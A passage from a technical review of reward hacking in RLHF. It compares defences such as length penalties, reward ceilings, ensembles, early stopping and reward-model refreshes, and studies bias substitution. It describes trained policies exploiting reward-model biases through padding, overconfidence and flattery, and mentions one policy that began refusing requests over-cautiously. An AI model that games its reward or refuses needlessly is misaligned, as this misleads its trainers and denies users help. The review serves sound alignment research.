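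Early stopping requires even fewer resources, and with good timing it would have matched PAR in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues evaluated three checkpoints from most runs, so their fronts give every method some of the benefit of early stopping. The right stopping point is hard to find because testing ten checkpoints on 300 prompts, with each pair of answers judged in both orders, takes 6,000 verdicts, and using a judge that favours length will lead to stopping too late.

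Miao and colleagues propose an automatic warning sign based on the share of responses so far from the starting policy's answers that such a distance would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This share stayed low early in training and rose sharply when exploitation began. The method works only with InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal space did not reliably match exploits. A single stopping point also has to suit every kind of prompt. InfoRM's win rate held up on helpfulness prompts while it was falling on harmlessness prompts, so stopping to prevent the decline in harmlessness would have cut short training on helpfulness.

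### Trade-offs

The costs below are relative to training one policy against one ordinary reward model.

| Defence | What a developer must know in advance | Compute and labels | Exploits it reaches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | The size of the length bias, ideally for each prompt | Almost no compute per run, but several runs to tune; no new labels | Padding | It punishes good long answers, or leaves padding that earns more than it costs |
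| Two-output reward model (ODIN) | Which feature to remove | One modified reward model; no new labels | The chosen feature | It can still favour the longer of two answers, or undervalue useful detail |
| Fixed reward ceiling | The normal range of scores | Almost no compute per run, but several runs to tune; no new labels | Any exploit that scores above the ceiling | It hides differences among the best answers and leaves errors below the ceiling |
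| Sigmoid around a reference answer (PAR) | Nothing about the exploit | One extra answer per prompt to generate and score; no new labels | Any exploit that depends on very high scores | It delays exploitation without ending it, and GRPO undoes much of its effect |
| Ensemble | Nothing about the exploit | Four or five reward models to train and run, and far more compute if each needs its own pretraining; no new labels | Errors that only some members make | All the members share a bias |
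| InfoRM with a distance penalty | How strongly to compress and how strongly to penalise distance | One modified reward model; no new labels | Exploits unlike the starting policy's answers | It misses exploits that resemble ordinary answers and may penalise unusual good ones |
| Stronger KL penalty | How much drift is safe | Almost no compute per run, but several runs to tune; no new labels | All exploits, by limiting drift | It limits real improvement too |
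| Early stopping | A trustworthy measure of quality | Less training, but repeated judging by people or a model | Exploits that appear late in training | A biased judge picks the wrong checkpoint, or training ends while some answers are still improving |
| Refresh | When to collect new data, and on which responses | New preference labels and more reward-model training each time | Exploits that raters recognise | Raters who share the bias teach it to the new reward model |

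## Does penalising one bias push the policy towards another?

A reward model usually has several biases, and a correction such as a length penalty removes only one. Anything else the reward model overrates still raises the score, so the policy may exploit that instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues call this bias substitution in *Reward Bias Substitution*. When they trained a small model with a length penalty, it became slightly more confident and much less accurate. The harm is fairly clear, but it is less clear whether the policy was exploiting a second bias or the pressure to shorten answers simply made them worse.

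### How one bias leads to another

According to research that Lamparth and colleagues review, language models write longer answers when they are unsure, because they add qualifications and alternatives. Reward models give the same answer a higher score when it comes with a higher stated confidence, and they can score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. Under a length penalty, a policy that cuts its hedges uses fewer tokens and also raises the reward model's score.

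A length penalty could also favour flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than answers that did not, after adjustment for the model and the post. But this is only a correlation, and the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on the same posts had no reliable link with length.

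The optimum formula shows how such links affect a policy. Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed under the reference policy, with correlation $\rho$, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. If the reward includes a term $a$ times length, multiplying the reference distribution by $\exp(r/\beta)$ raises average length by $a/\beta$ and moves average confidence by $\rho a/\beta$. Removing the term reverses both changes, so average confidence shifts by

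$$\Delta_{\text{conf}} = -\frac{\rho a}{\beta}$$

If longer answers hedge more, $\rho$ is negative and confidence rises. With $\rho=-0.3$ and $a=\beta=0.5$, it rises by 0.3 standard deviations.

The reward for confidence does not appear in this expression, so in this simple model confidence would rise by the same amount even if the reward model did not reward it. It rises because shorter answers contain fewer hedges. A rise in confidence after a length penalty is therefore weak evidence that the policy has found a second bias to exploit. Varying the reward for confidence as well as the length penalty would give stronger evidence.

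### The GRPO experiment

Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter chat model, against an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. They subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from the reward, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times for 600 updates. They then tested the policies on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For each TriviaQA question, the policy gave its best guess and the probability that it was right.

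| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence against correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

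AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean the confidence carries no information. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With $\lambda=8$, the changes in TriviaQA accuracy, confidence, AUROC and calibration error were all statistically significant. With $\lambda=4$, the signs of overconfidence were at or near the edge of significance. Sycophancy, in the last row, shows no clear trend.

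The size of the harm is uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda=8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling 1,000 questions accounts for only about three points on either side, so most of the width must come from differences between the four runs, and the penalty probably did far more damage in some than in others.

Most of the growth in overconfidence also came from lost accuracy. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 at $\lambda=0$ and by 0.43 at $\lambda=8$. Higher confidence accounted for only 0.04 of that 0.19 increase.

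### Could shorter answers explain the result?

The control runs, which had no penalty, kept the starting model's accuracy and confidence, so RLHF alone did not cause the change. The steady MMLU scores make a general loss of knowledge unlikely. Raising every confidence score without changing their order would leave AUROC unchanged, so the fall in AUROC means the policy did more than that.

Pressure to be brief could still do the damage directly. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so the test would probably miss harm that appears only when a model has to write its own answer. Length penalties can also reduce accuracy in maths training, which has no learned reward model to exploit. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) states that performance often falls when developers simply add a length penalty to a correctness reward. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once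 answers become shorter than the model needs. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared several penalties on three models and found that accuracy first rises with length and then falls, so a penalty can help or hurt depending on how long a model's answers are at the start.

The comparison with maths is imperfect because a maths model needs tokens for its working, whereas a TriviaQA answer is only a guess and a number, whichever penalty is used. If brevity caused the loss, it probably did so by changing the policy's general habits during training, rather than by cutting off useful reasoning in the test.

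A bigger weakness is that the unpenalised policy had hardly exploited length. Its answers were only 12 tokens longer than the starting model's, partly because training cut every response off at 256 tokens. The stronger penalty pushed answers 22 tokens below the starting length. Lamparth and colleagues used fixed penalties instead of fitting them to the reward model's length bias, so $\lambda=8$ may have been too large. The experiment is a fair warning about overly strong penalties, but it doesn't show what happens when a well-sized penalty removes real padding.

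Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count refusals or test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) introduces corrections that remove a chosen bias from a reward model's internal representation, including biases about confidence and uncertainty. Repeating the GRPO runs with the confidence bias removed would test its role directly. If TriviaQA accuracy fell just as far, the policy's exploitation of that bias could not be the main cause.

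Other evidence makes substitution plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. An independent audit of the same Skywork reward model found that it gives extra reward for triple spaces between words, invented quotations and made-up supporting details, so a policy had other biases to exploit. In another team's experiment, a policy trained with a length penalty began refusing requests over-cautiously, but nobody measured whether it refused more than an unpenalised policy. The clearest precedent is a 2023 image-classification study, which found that removing one misleading cue made models rely more on another.

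### What a fixed test set can reveal

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the optimal policies with and without it. They check whether the true reward changes and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes. A feature is spurious if it does not affect the true reward once the prompt and the other features are known.

| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
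|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the $\lambda=8$ runs as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for the true reward. The label is reasonable under this definition, but the definition doesn't require the policy to exploit the second feature. Shorter answers that merely lost their hedges and became less accurate would also count as harmful substitution. Even a fall in another bias counts as a change, so a length penalty that also reduced flattery could be classed as a contaminated success at best.

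Developers often judge a correction by scoring a fixed set of responses before and after it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true reward of every test response is known. The proof keeps the reward model, correction and test set fixed and changes only the reference policy.

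Suppose each response has a length $y_1$, a confidence $y_2$ and a quality $y_3$. The true reward is $y_3$, the reward model gives $y_1+y_2+y_3$, and the correction subtracts $y_1$. Under the reference policy, the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Length has correlation $\rho$ with confidence and $\kappa$ with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. By the same calculation as before, the correction changes average confidence by $-\rho/\beta$ and average true reward by $-\kappa/\beta$. With $\beta=1$, four reference policies give four different results:

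| ρ | κ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test responses and all their scores are identical in the four cases, so anything calculated from them is identical too. Adding more test responses or measuring more features does not help. (The paper's own example uses a positive $\rho$, which makes confidence fall, but the argument is the same.)

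The theorem assumes no fixed connection between the test set and the reference policy. If the test responses come from that policy and $\beta$ is known, a developer can weight each one by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and estimate both changes without training anything. The estimates become unreliable when the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives, which is when exploitation is most likely.

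The theorem also shows only that fixed tests can mislead, not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench, a standard fixed test, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO. Fixed tests are useful for discarding bad reward models, but passing one doesn't guarantee that a correction works.

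Measurements on the trained policies can separate the classes, almost by definition. A developer trains one policy with the correction and one without, then compares their true rewards and their spurious features. The formal result needs several assumptions:

- The developer can measure the true reward of the policies' responses.
- The developer knows which features are spurious and measures all of them.
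- Rewards and features are bounded on the reference policy's responses, and no feature is just a combination of the others.
- Each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. This fails for some pairs, since a five-word answer cannot contain twenty bullet points.

The classification also uses only averages, so it would miss a policy that became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones by the same amount.

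### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing length corrections on five reward models. One is Fein and colleagues' probe, which finds and removes the direction in a reward model's final layer that separates long from short answers to the same prompt. The other is a calibration method from 2025 that fits a smooth curve of reward against length over many scored answers and subtracts the curve. For each prompt, Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 answers with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and selected the one each reward model scored highest.

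The calibration cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on pooled answers. But best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt, so the table gives the average correlation within prompts on AlpacaEval. It also gives the length-adjusted win rate of answers chosen after each correction against those chosen before it.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, probe | Correlation, calibration | Win rate, probe | Win rate, calibration |
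|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| RewardBench 2 Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

The calibration reversed the length bias of all three Skywork models, and in two of them the new bias was stronger than the original. To see how this can happen, suppose a reward model scores essays around 8 and short factual answers around 4, with no length bias within either group. Essays are longer, so a curve fitted to all the scores includes the four-point gap as an effect of length. Subtracting the curve then penalises the longer of two essays, although length had not biased their original scores.

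On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the calibration instead left all five reward models favouring longer answers. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points with the RewardBench 2 model and changed by less than a point with the others. The probe changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, except with the old DeBERTa model, where it raised accuracy by 3.6 points.

These tests provide evidence of overcorrection and of misleading pooled statistics. They do not show substitution, because nobody measured whether the chosen answers became more confident or more flattering. Most of the win rates are close to 50%. An independent repeat would be useful, because Fein and Lamparth helped to develop the probe, which did better overall, and because they ran the calibration at one setting without tuning it for each reward model.

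In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the reward for maths answers was a frozen value network's score minus a fraction of a fitted length curve. With no correction, answers became 35% shorter during training. As the fraction increased, length changed by −4%, +13% and, with the full correction, +34%. The full correction had replaced a bias towards short answers with a bias towards long ones, so the policy was still exploiting length.

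### The survey of 30 papers

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference training. None reported enough evidence for a clean success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the new tests above. Another twelve reported better results from the trained or selected policy, but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The other thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the true reward.

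*ODIN* is among the twelve. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* is among the thirteen. Its sycophancy test, for example, measures how accurately a reward model handles fixed examples that include flattering but wrong answers, which cannot show how a policy would behave after training on that reward. None of the 30 papers measured the trained policy's confidence. This gap in the evidence doesn't mean that the methods failed.

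### Testing a length penalty

A good test would train policies without the penalty and with it at several strengths, from at least two unrelated starting models. Varying the strength can separate two kinds of overcorrection. If a weaker penalty improves the true reward, the original was too strong, whereas if no strength helps, length was probably a real indicator of quality.

The developer should measure confidence, sycophancy, formatting and refusals as well as length, all on the trained policies' own answers. It should also use more than one measure of the true reward, because the penalty in the Llama experiment would have looked harmless on MMLU alone. It should compute correlations between reward and length across answers to the same prompt.

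The developer should also report how much the penalty changes the spread of the rewards. Rescaling the rewards acts like changing $\beta$ but leaves all rankings the same, so part of a correction's apparent effect may come from a KL penalty that is stronger or weaker relative to the rewards.

The GRPO experiment lacks a control that would be easy to add. A developer could instruct the starting model to answer in about 170 tokens and measure its accuracy and confidence. If both matched the penalised policy's, brevity alone could explain the result. Even a thorough test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures.

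### Does clipping avoid the problem?

Clipping falls outside the paper's definition of a correction for a single bias because it does not remove a chosen feature from the reward, but it can still change which exploit the policy uses. Suppose ordinary answers score 4, padding adds 3 points and an overconfident tone adds 1. The reference policy gives 80% ordinary answers, 10% padded and 10% overconfident, and $\beta=0.5$.

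| | Ordinary | Padded | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Optimal policy, no ceiling | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Optimal policy, ceiling of 5 | 35% | 32% | 32% |

The ceiling increases the share of overconfident answers about 18-fold, because padding no longer earns more reward than overconfidence. But the total share of exploits falls from 98% to 65%, so if padding and overconfidence do similar harm, the true reward rises and the outcome is a contaminated success.

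A smooth bound such as PAR's sigmoid can shift exploitation in the same way, and this is even harder to judge on a fixed test set. With a fixed reference answer for each prompt, the sigmoid keeps every pair of answers in the same order, so the reward model's ranking accuracy does not change. Lamparth and colleagues list PAR as undetermined in their survey. Fu and colleagues measured win rates and response lengths in their PAR experiments, but not whether the policy became more confident or sycophantic.

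## Why does a fixed reward model go out of date, and how can it be refreshed?

A refresh tries to correct the reward model's mistakes, which a length penalty or a reward ceiling leaves in place. Developers need refreshes because a reward model that was accurate on the starting policy's responses can become badly wrong as the responses change, even though its own parameters stay the same.

### How an accurate reward model becomes a wrong one

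Suppose an answer's true value depends only on its length. With $x$ for the length in hundreds of tokens, let the value be

$$v(x) = x - \frac{x^2}{8}$$

This rises up to 400 tokens and falls after that. Suppose also that the reward model is very simple and can only learn a straight line, $r(x)=wx$. For two answers of lengths $a$ and $b$, the true difference in value is

$$v(a)-v(b) = (a-b)\left(1-\frac{a+b}{8}\right)$$

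so the slope that fits this pair is $1-(a+b)/8$. The starting policy writes answers of 100 to 300 tokens, spread evenly, so $a+b$ averages 4 and the best slope is about +0.5. If developers refit the model on answers of 500 to 700 tokens, $a+b$ averages 12 and the slope becomes −0.5.

| Length in tokens | True value | Score, first reward model | Score, refitted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 |
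| 400 | 2.0 | 2 | −2 |
| 600 | 1.5 | 3 | −3 |
| 800 | 0.0 | 4 | −4 |

Between 100 and 300 tokens the first reward model ranks every pair correctly, so a test on held-out pairs from the starting policy would find no fault. Between 500 and 700 tokens it ranks every pair wrongly. As a policy optimised against it moves from 200 tokens to 800, the score climbs throughout, but true value rises at first and then the policy loses all of that gain, as in the overoptimisation curve. A million more labels on short answers would only make the estimate of the +0.5 slope more precise.

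The refitted model ranks correctly only the answers the policy gives now, which is enough for the next few updates. It is no better in general, since it ranks every pair of short answers wrongly.

In the example, the responses shift and the reward model is too simple to be right at every length. If it could learn a quadratic curve, enough labels on short answers would determine the value at every length. Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, so they can fit many curves to the short answers about equally well. Those curves disagree at 600 tokens, and the old data don't determine which one is right. New labels at 600 tokens help in both cases, while making better use of old labels helps mainly when the reward model is too simple.

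Even a very large reward model gives each response only a single score. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit all three preferences, and the best compromise depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Munos, Valko and colleagues prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that produced the responses, even with unlimited data. A model that takes both responses as input and predicts the winner mostly avoids this dependence, although it still has to extrapolate to kinds of response that weren't in its training data.

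A fixed reward does not always go out of date quickly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against a fixed judge that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 sampled answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. This was a short run on questions with an answer key, so it is weak evidence about months of chat training. Still, it does mean developers should measure staleness instead of assuming it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement between different verifiers, and responses with unusually high rewards but weak independent support.

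### Why more of the old labels cannot help

Ackermann and colleagues generalise this argument. Let $\pi_1$ be the starting policy and $\pi_i$ a later one, and let $L_i(\theta)$ be the usual Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$, averaged over pairs of responses from $\pi_i$. With unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses, training finds the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimise $L_1$. The best parameters for the later policy are the $\theta^*$ that minimise $L_i$. By definition $L_i(\theta^\circ)\ge L_i(\theta^*)$, and if the reward model cannot match raters' preferences everywhere, the gap generally remains however many of these labels developers collect. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent. In the length example, $\theta^\circ$ is +0.5 and $\theta^*$ is −0.5.

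Importance weighting offers a repair that needs no new labels. Each old pair counts in proportion to how much more likely the current policy is to produce it:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

If both answers in a pair have become three times as likely, the pair gets a weight of nine. The weighted loss, averaged over the old data, equals $L_i$, so with enough labels the fitted parameters approach $\theta^*$.

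The price is variance, because a few pairs with huge weights can dominate the fit. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no pair's loss exceeds $C$, Ackermann and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the fitted parameters $\tilde\theta$ satisfy

$$L_i(\tilde\theta)-L_i(\theta^*)\;\le\;4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + WC\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of labelled pairs, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$, which shrinks as $N$ grows, measures how easily the reward model can fit random noise. With $W=100$, the last term is 100 times as large as it would be without weights, and reducing it to that size would take 10,000 times as many labels.

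Weighting also can't supply information that the old data lack. In the length example, the slope fitted to any two answers of at most 300 tokens is at least 0.25, so no weighting of those pairs can make the slope negative.

### New labels from people or from an AI judge

The plain form of a refresh gets its information from new judgements:

1. Developers sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current policy.
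2. People or an AI judge choose the better response.
3. Developers retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, usually together with some of the old ones.
4. They check it on new comparisons that they kept out of the training data.
5. They resume policy training against the new reward model, and repeat the process later.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes this loop and points out a weakness in the first step. If the policy rarely produces the best kind of answer, random sampling may never show one to a rater.

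The most direct remedy is to have people label the responses on which the reward model is now least reliable, but this is expensive and slow. Meta has done it on a large scale for social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the chat model, with annotators comparing responses in recent conversations. Meta filtered out pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score those features. Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested on users raised engagement over the baseline. Each cycle changed the training data, the fine-tuning and the reward models together, so these tests can't show how much the refreshed reward models contributed. Engagement is also a doubtful measure of what is good for users.

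An AI judge costs far less per label and can keep up with training. The new information then comes from what the judge has already learned, and the labels also carry its errors. A judge that favours long answers would label the padded answer as better at every refresh. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the judge's ability limits how good the reward model can become.

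*EvoLM* (2026) keeps the judge frozen but refreshes its instructions. A second model writes a scoring rubric for each question, and the judge applies it. Training alternates between equal numbers of updates to the policy and to the rubric writer, which learns from pairs of the policy's recent outputs. This can sharpen the criteria as answers improve, but it cannot correct an error that the judge makes whatever rubric it is given.

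### Pseudo-labels from the policy's own samples

Some methods generate preference labels without asking anyone. An early example is Reward Learning on Policy, which Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, based on the idea that the answer a model gives most consistently is probably the best one. After ordinary RLHF, their stronger variant works as follows:

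1. The trained policy writes ten answers to each instruction.
2. A small language model groups answers that imply each other and so mean the same thing.
3. If the largest group holds at least half the answers, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred response, and a random answer from outside the group becomes the rejected one. Otherwise the method skips the instruction.
4. The reward model trains again on the human labels and these pseudo-labels together.
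5. A new policy trains from the original fine-tuned model against the new reward model.

With LLaMA-7B, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% with ordinary PPO to 50.2%, according to simulated annotators. In a separate experiment with human labels and human judges, it rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. These gains are small, since the sampling error on each figure is nearly two points with 805 test instructions.

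The pseudo-labels were poor. They matched the simulated annotators' choices 59% of the time, compared with 56% for labels from the reward model's own scores and 52%, barely better than chance, for labels from the policy acting as judge. The preferred answers were also longer (510 characters against 449), so the procedure could strengthen a length bias. A more basic problem is that exploitation makes outputs more alike. Once an exploit appears in most of the policy's answers, those answers may form the largest group, and the method would then label the exploit as preferred. When Ackermann and colleagues built their own version of the method for a summarisation task, it did worse than plain PPO on average, and its results varied widely between runs.

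Wang, Wu and colleagues refresh the reward model using only its own scores. Their method, SAVE, adds an output that predicts the average score for each prompt. Before each policy update, SAVE treats responses that score well above that average as positive examples and those well below it as negative examples, and trains the reward model to widen the gap between them. Average accuracy on six fixed tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. The trained policy's win rate rose from 30.2% to 33.9% on Arena-Hard and from 51.7% to 54.2% on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval.

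These gains don't show that SAVE can correct a reward model's mistakes. In the length example, the first reward model scores a 700-token answer above a 500-token one, so SAVE would label the longer answer as better and reinforce the error. SAVE may help when the reward model is right on most new responses but has low confidence. Errors made with high confidence have to be corrected using another source.

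### Reweighting the labels that developers already have

Ackermann and colleagues tested importance weighting in a simulation. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs of responses and later judged the trained policies. After each stage of 100,000 policy samples, they retrained the reward model on the same labels with new weights. The table gives win rates against the reference responses in each dataset. They trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model with GRPO instead of PPO.

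| Policy and task | Starting policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
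| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. The gains are large on summaries and small on chat. Three stages also scored higher than PPO, 70.4% to 57.0%, when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge. For the same number of policy samples, three stages took only about 19% longer than plain PPO (653 minutes against 549 on eight A100 GPUs). The method does need the starting policy's probability for every labelled response, which rules out much public preference data.

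It is less clear that the reweighting produced these gains. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues replaced each weight $w$ by

$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9+0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}$$

This weight cannot exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that had become $e^{100}$ times less likely would still get a weight of about 0.90. The retrained reward model was therefore trained with almost the same loss as the original.

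The method also moves the reference policy for the KL penalty at each stage, and an ablation suggests that this accounted for most of the improvement. In single runs on summaries, plain PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference while keeping the old reward model gave 67.5%, and the full method gave 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Retraining the reward model therefore added between one and four points, depending on whether the two-stage or three-stage run is the right comparison. Results for this policy varied by about three points between seeds. Stronger weights, with powers from 0.003 to 0.03, gave between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend.

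None of this invalidates the theorem. In a two-dimensional toy problem with a tiny reward model and full weights, three rounds of reweighting came close to the best possible reward, while ordinary PPO stalled. But the language-model results are better evidence for moving the KL reference than for reweighting old labels.

### Matching new responses to old ones

Domain adaptation is meant to make a model trained on labelled data work on a different kind of data that has no labels. In a refresh, the labelled data would be the starting policy's responses, and the unlabelled data would be the current policy's. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces one such method, DIAL, which gives a language model two outputs, a reward and a critic. The reward output learns to fit the old labels. At the same time, the critic learns to tell the two kinds of text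 apart using the language model's internal representations, and the language model learns representations that the critic cannot separate.

Wu and Choudhury bound the error on the new data by

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \frac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

where $K$ limits how fast the reward can change with its input. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the old data to make them match the new. In the length example $K$ is 0.5 and the distance is 4, so the second term is 1. Since the error cannot exceed 1 anyway, the bound guarantees nothing there.

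DIAL adds no new judgements. It relies on the assumption that raters want the same things from both kinds of text once the superficial differences are gone. In the length example, if it matched the longest new answers with the longest old ones, it would carry the wrong slope over to the new answers.

In Wu and Choudhury's tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, DIAL raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when moving from English to other languages, from 67.1% to 70.3% when moving from clean to noisy text, and from 84.5% to 92.0% when moving from ten labelled examples to a full dataset. The test closest to a policy whose answers keep getting longer moved from short argument fragments to full student essays, and DIAL helped little there. It raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556, while a simpler method reached 0.562 and real labels on the essays gave 0.855. These tests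 all use fixed datasets, whereas training also pushes a policy towards the reward model's remaining errors.

### Updating the reward model alongside the policy

Developers can also drop the separate stages and update both models throughout training. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, did this for maths. Their reward model sees the question, a reference answer and the policy's solution. Each training step has two parts:

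1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. The reward model trains on one pair per problem. The better answer is a solution that a rule-based checker marked correct. The worse one is the same solution after an assistant language model has rewritten it to reach a wrong answer, which the checker then confirms is wrong.

The new information comes from the checker. On a test set, 96% of the solutions it marked correct were correct, but it recognised only 63% of all correct solutions because it often failed to parse unusual formats. It is therefore a good source of positive examples but a worse source of negative ones, which explains the rewriting.

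With a fixed copy of the same reward model, rewards jumped towards the maximum after about 120 steps while accuracy collapsed. (The fixed judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* ran for only 100 steps, with smaller batches.) A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 54.9% accuracy on five maths benchmarks before training. Hong and colleagues report 38.9% after training with the fixed reward model, although the five scores they list average only 29.2%. Training with Cooper raised average accuracy to 58.0%, and the reward model's accuracy stayed near 89.7% throughout.

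However, using the checker directly as the reward gave 57.5%, so nearly all of Cooper's advantage over the fixed reward model was available without a reward model. Cooper also requires training a second model at every step and using an assistant model to write wrong answers. It shows that continual updates can prevent a collapse when a checker can supply trustworthy labels automatically, but chat has no such checker.

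In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator against a reward model that scores the generator's unfinished internal frames. With a fixed reward model, 1,000 updates raised the reward from 0.64 to 0.74, but a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28 because the generator had learned to make nearly still videos.

The CoRe method updates the reward model's scoring layers ten times for each generator update. Each update teaches the reward model to score a real video that people liked above the generator's latest video for the same prompt, and above a real video that people disliked. CoRe needs no new human labels because it assumes the liked real video is better than the generated one. The comparison between the two real videos stops the reward model from merely learning to tell real videos from generated ones.

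Even with updates this frequent, motion in runs without extra safeguards first improved and then fell to between 17 and 19, lower than with the fixed reward model. CoRe therefore stops rewarding a generated video once it scores as high as the matching real one, and adds terms that keep the generator close to real footage. The full method raised the total score on VBench, a video benchmark, from 83.96 to 84.92 and took about 8 GPU-hours. But Su and colleagues trained each of the compared variants for only 100 generator updates after a shared warm-up, whereas the unprotected runs took several hundred steps to fail. A longer run would test stability better.

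### What else has to change at a refresh

A new reward model makes other parts of the training loop out of date. PPO's value network still predicts the old reward. If the new model scores ordinary answers to one prompt 3 points lower, an ordinary answer to that prompt looks 3 points worse than expected, and the first updates wrongly push the policy away from it. The optimiser also keeps running averages of past gradients, which point towards what the old reward favoured. Ackermann and colleagues reset both, but the new value network was inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples of each stage. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no value network.

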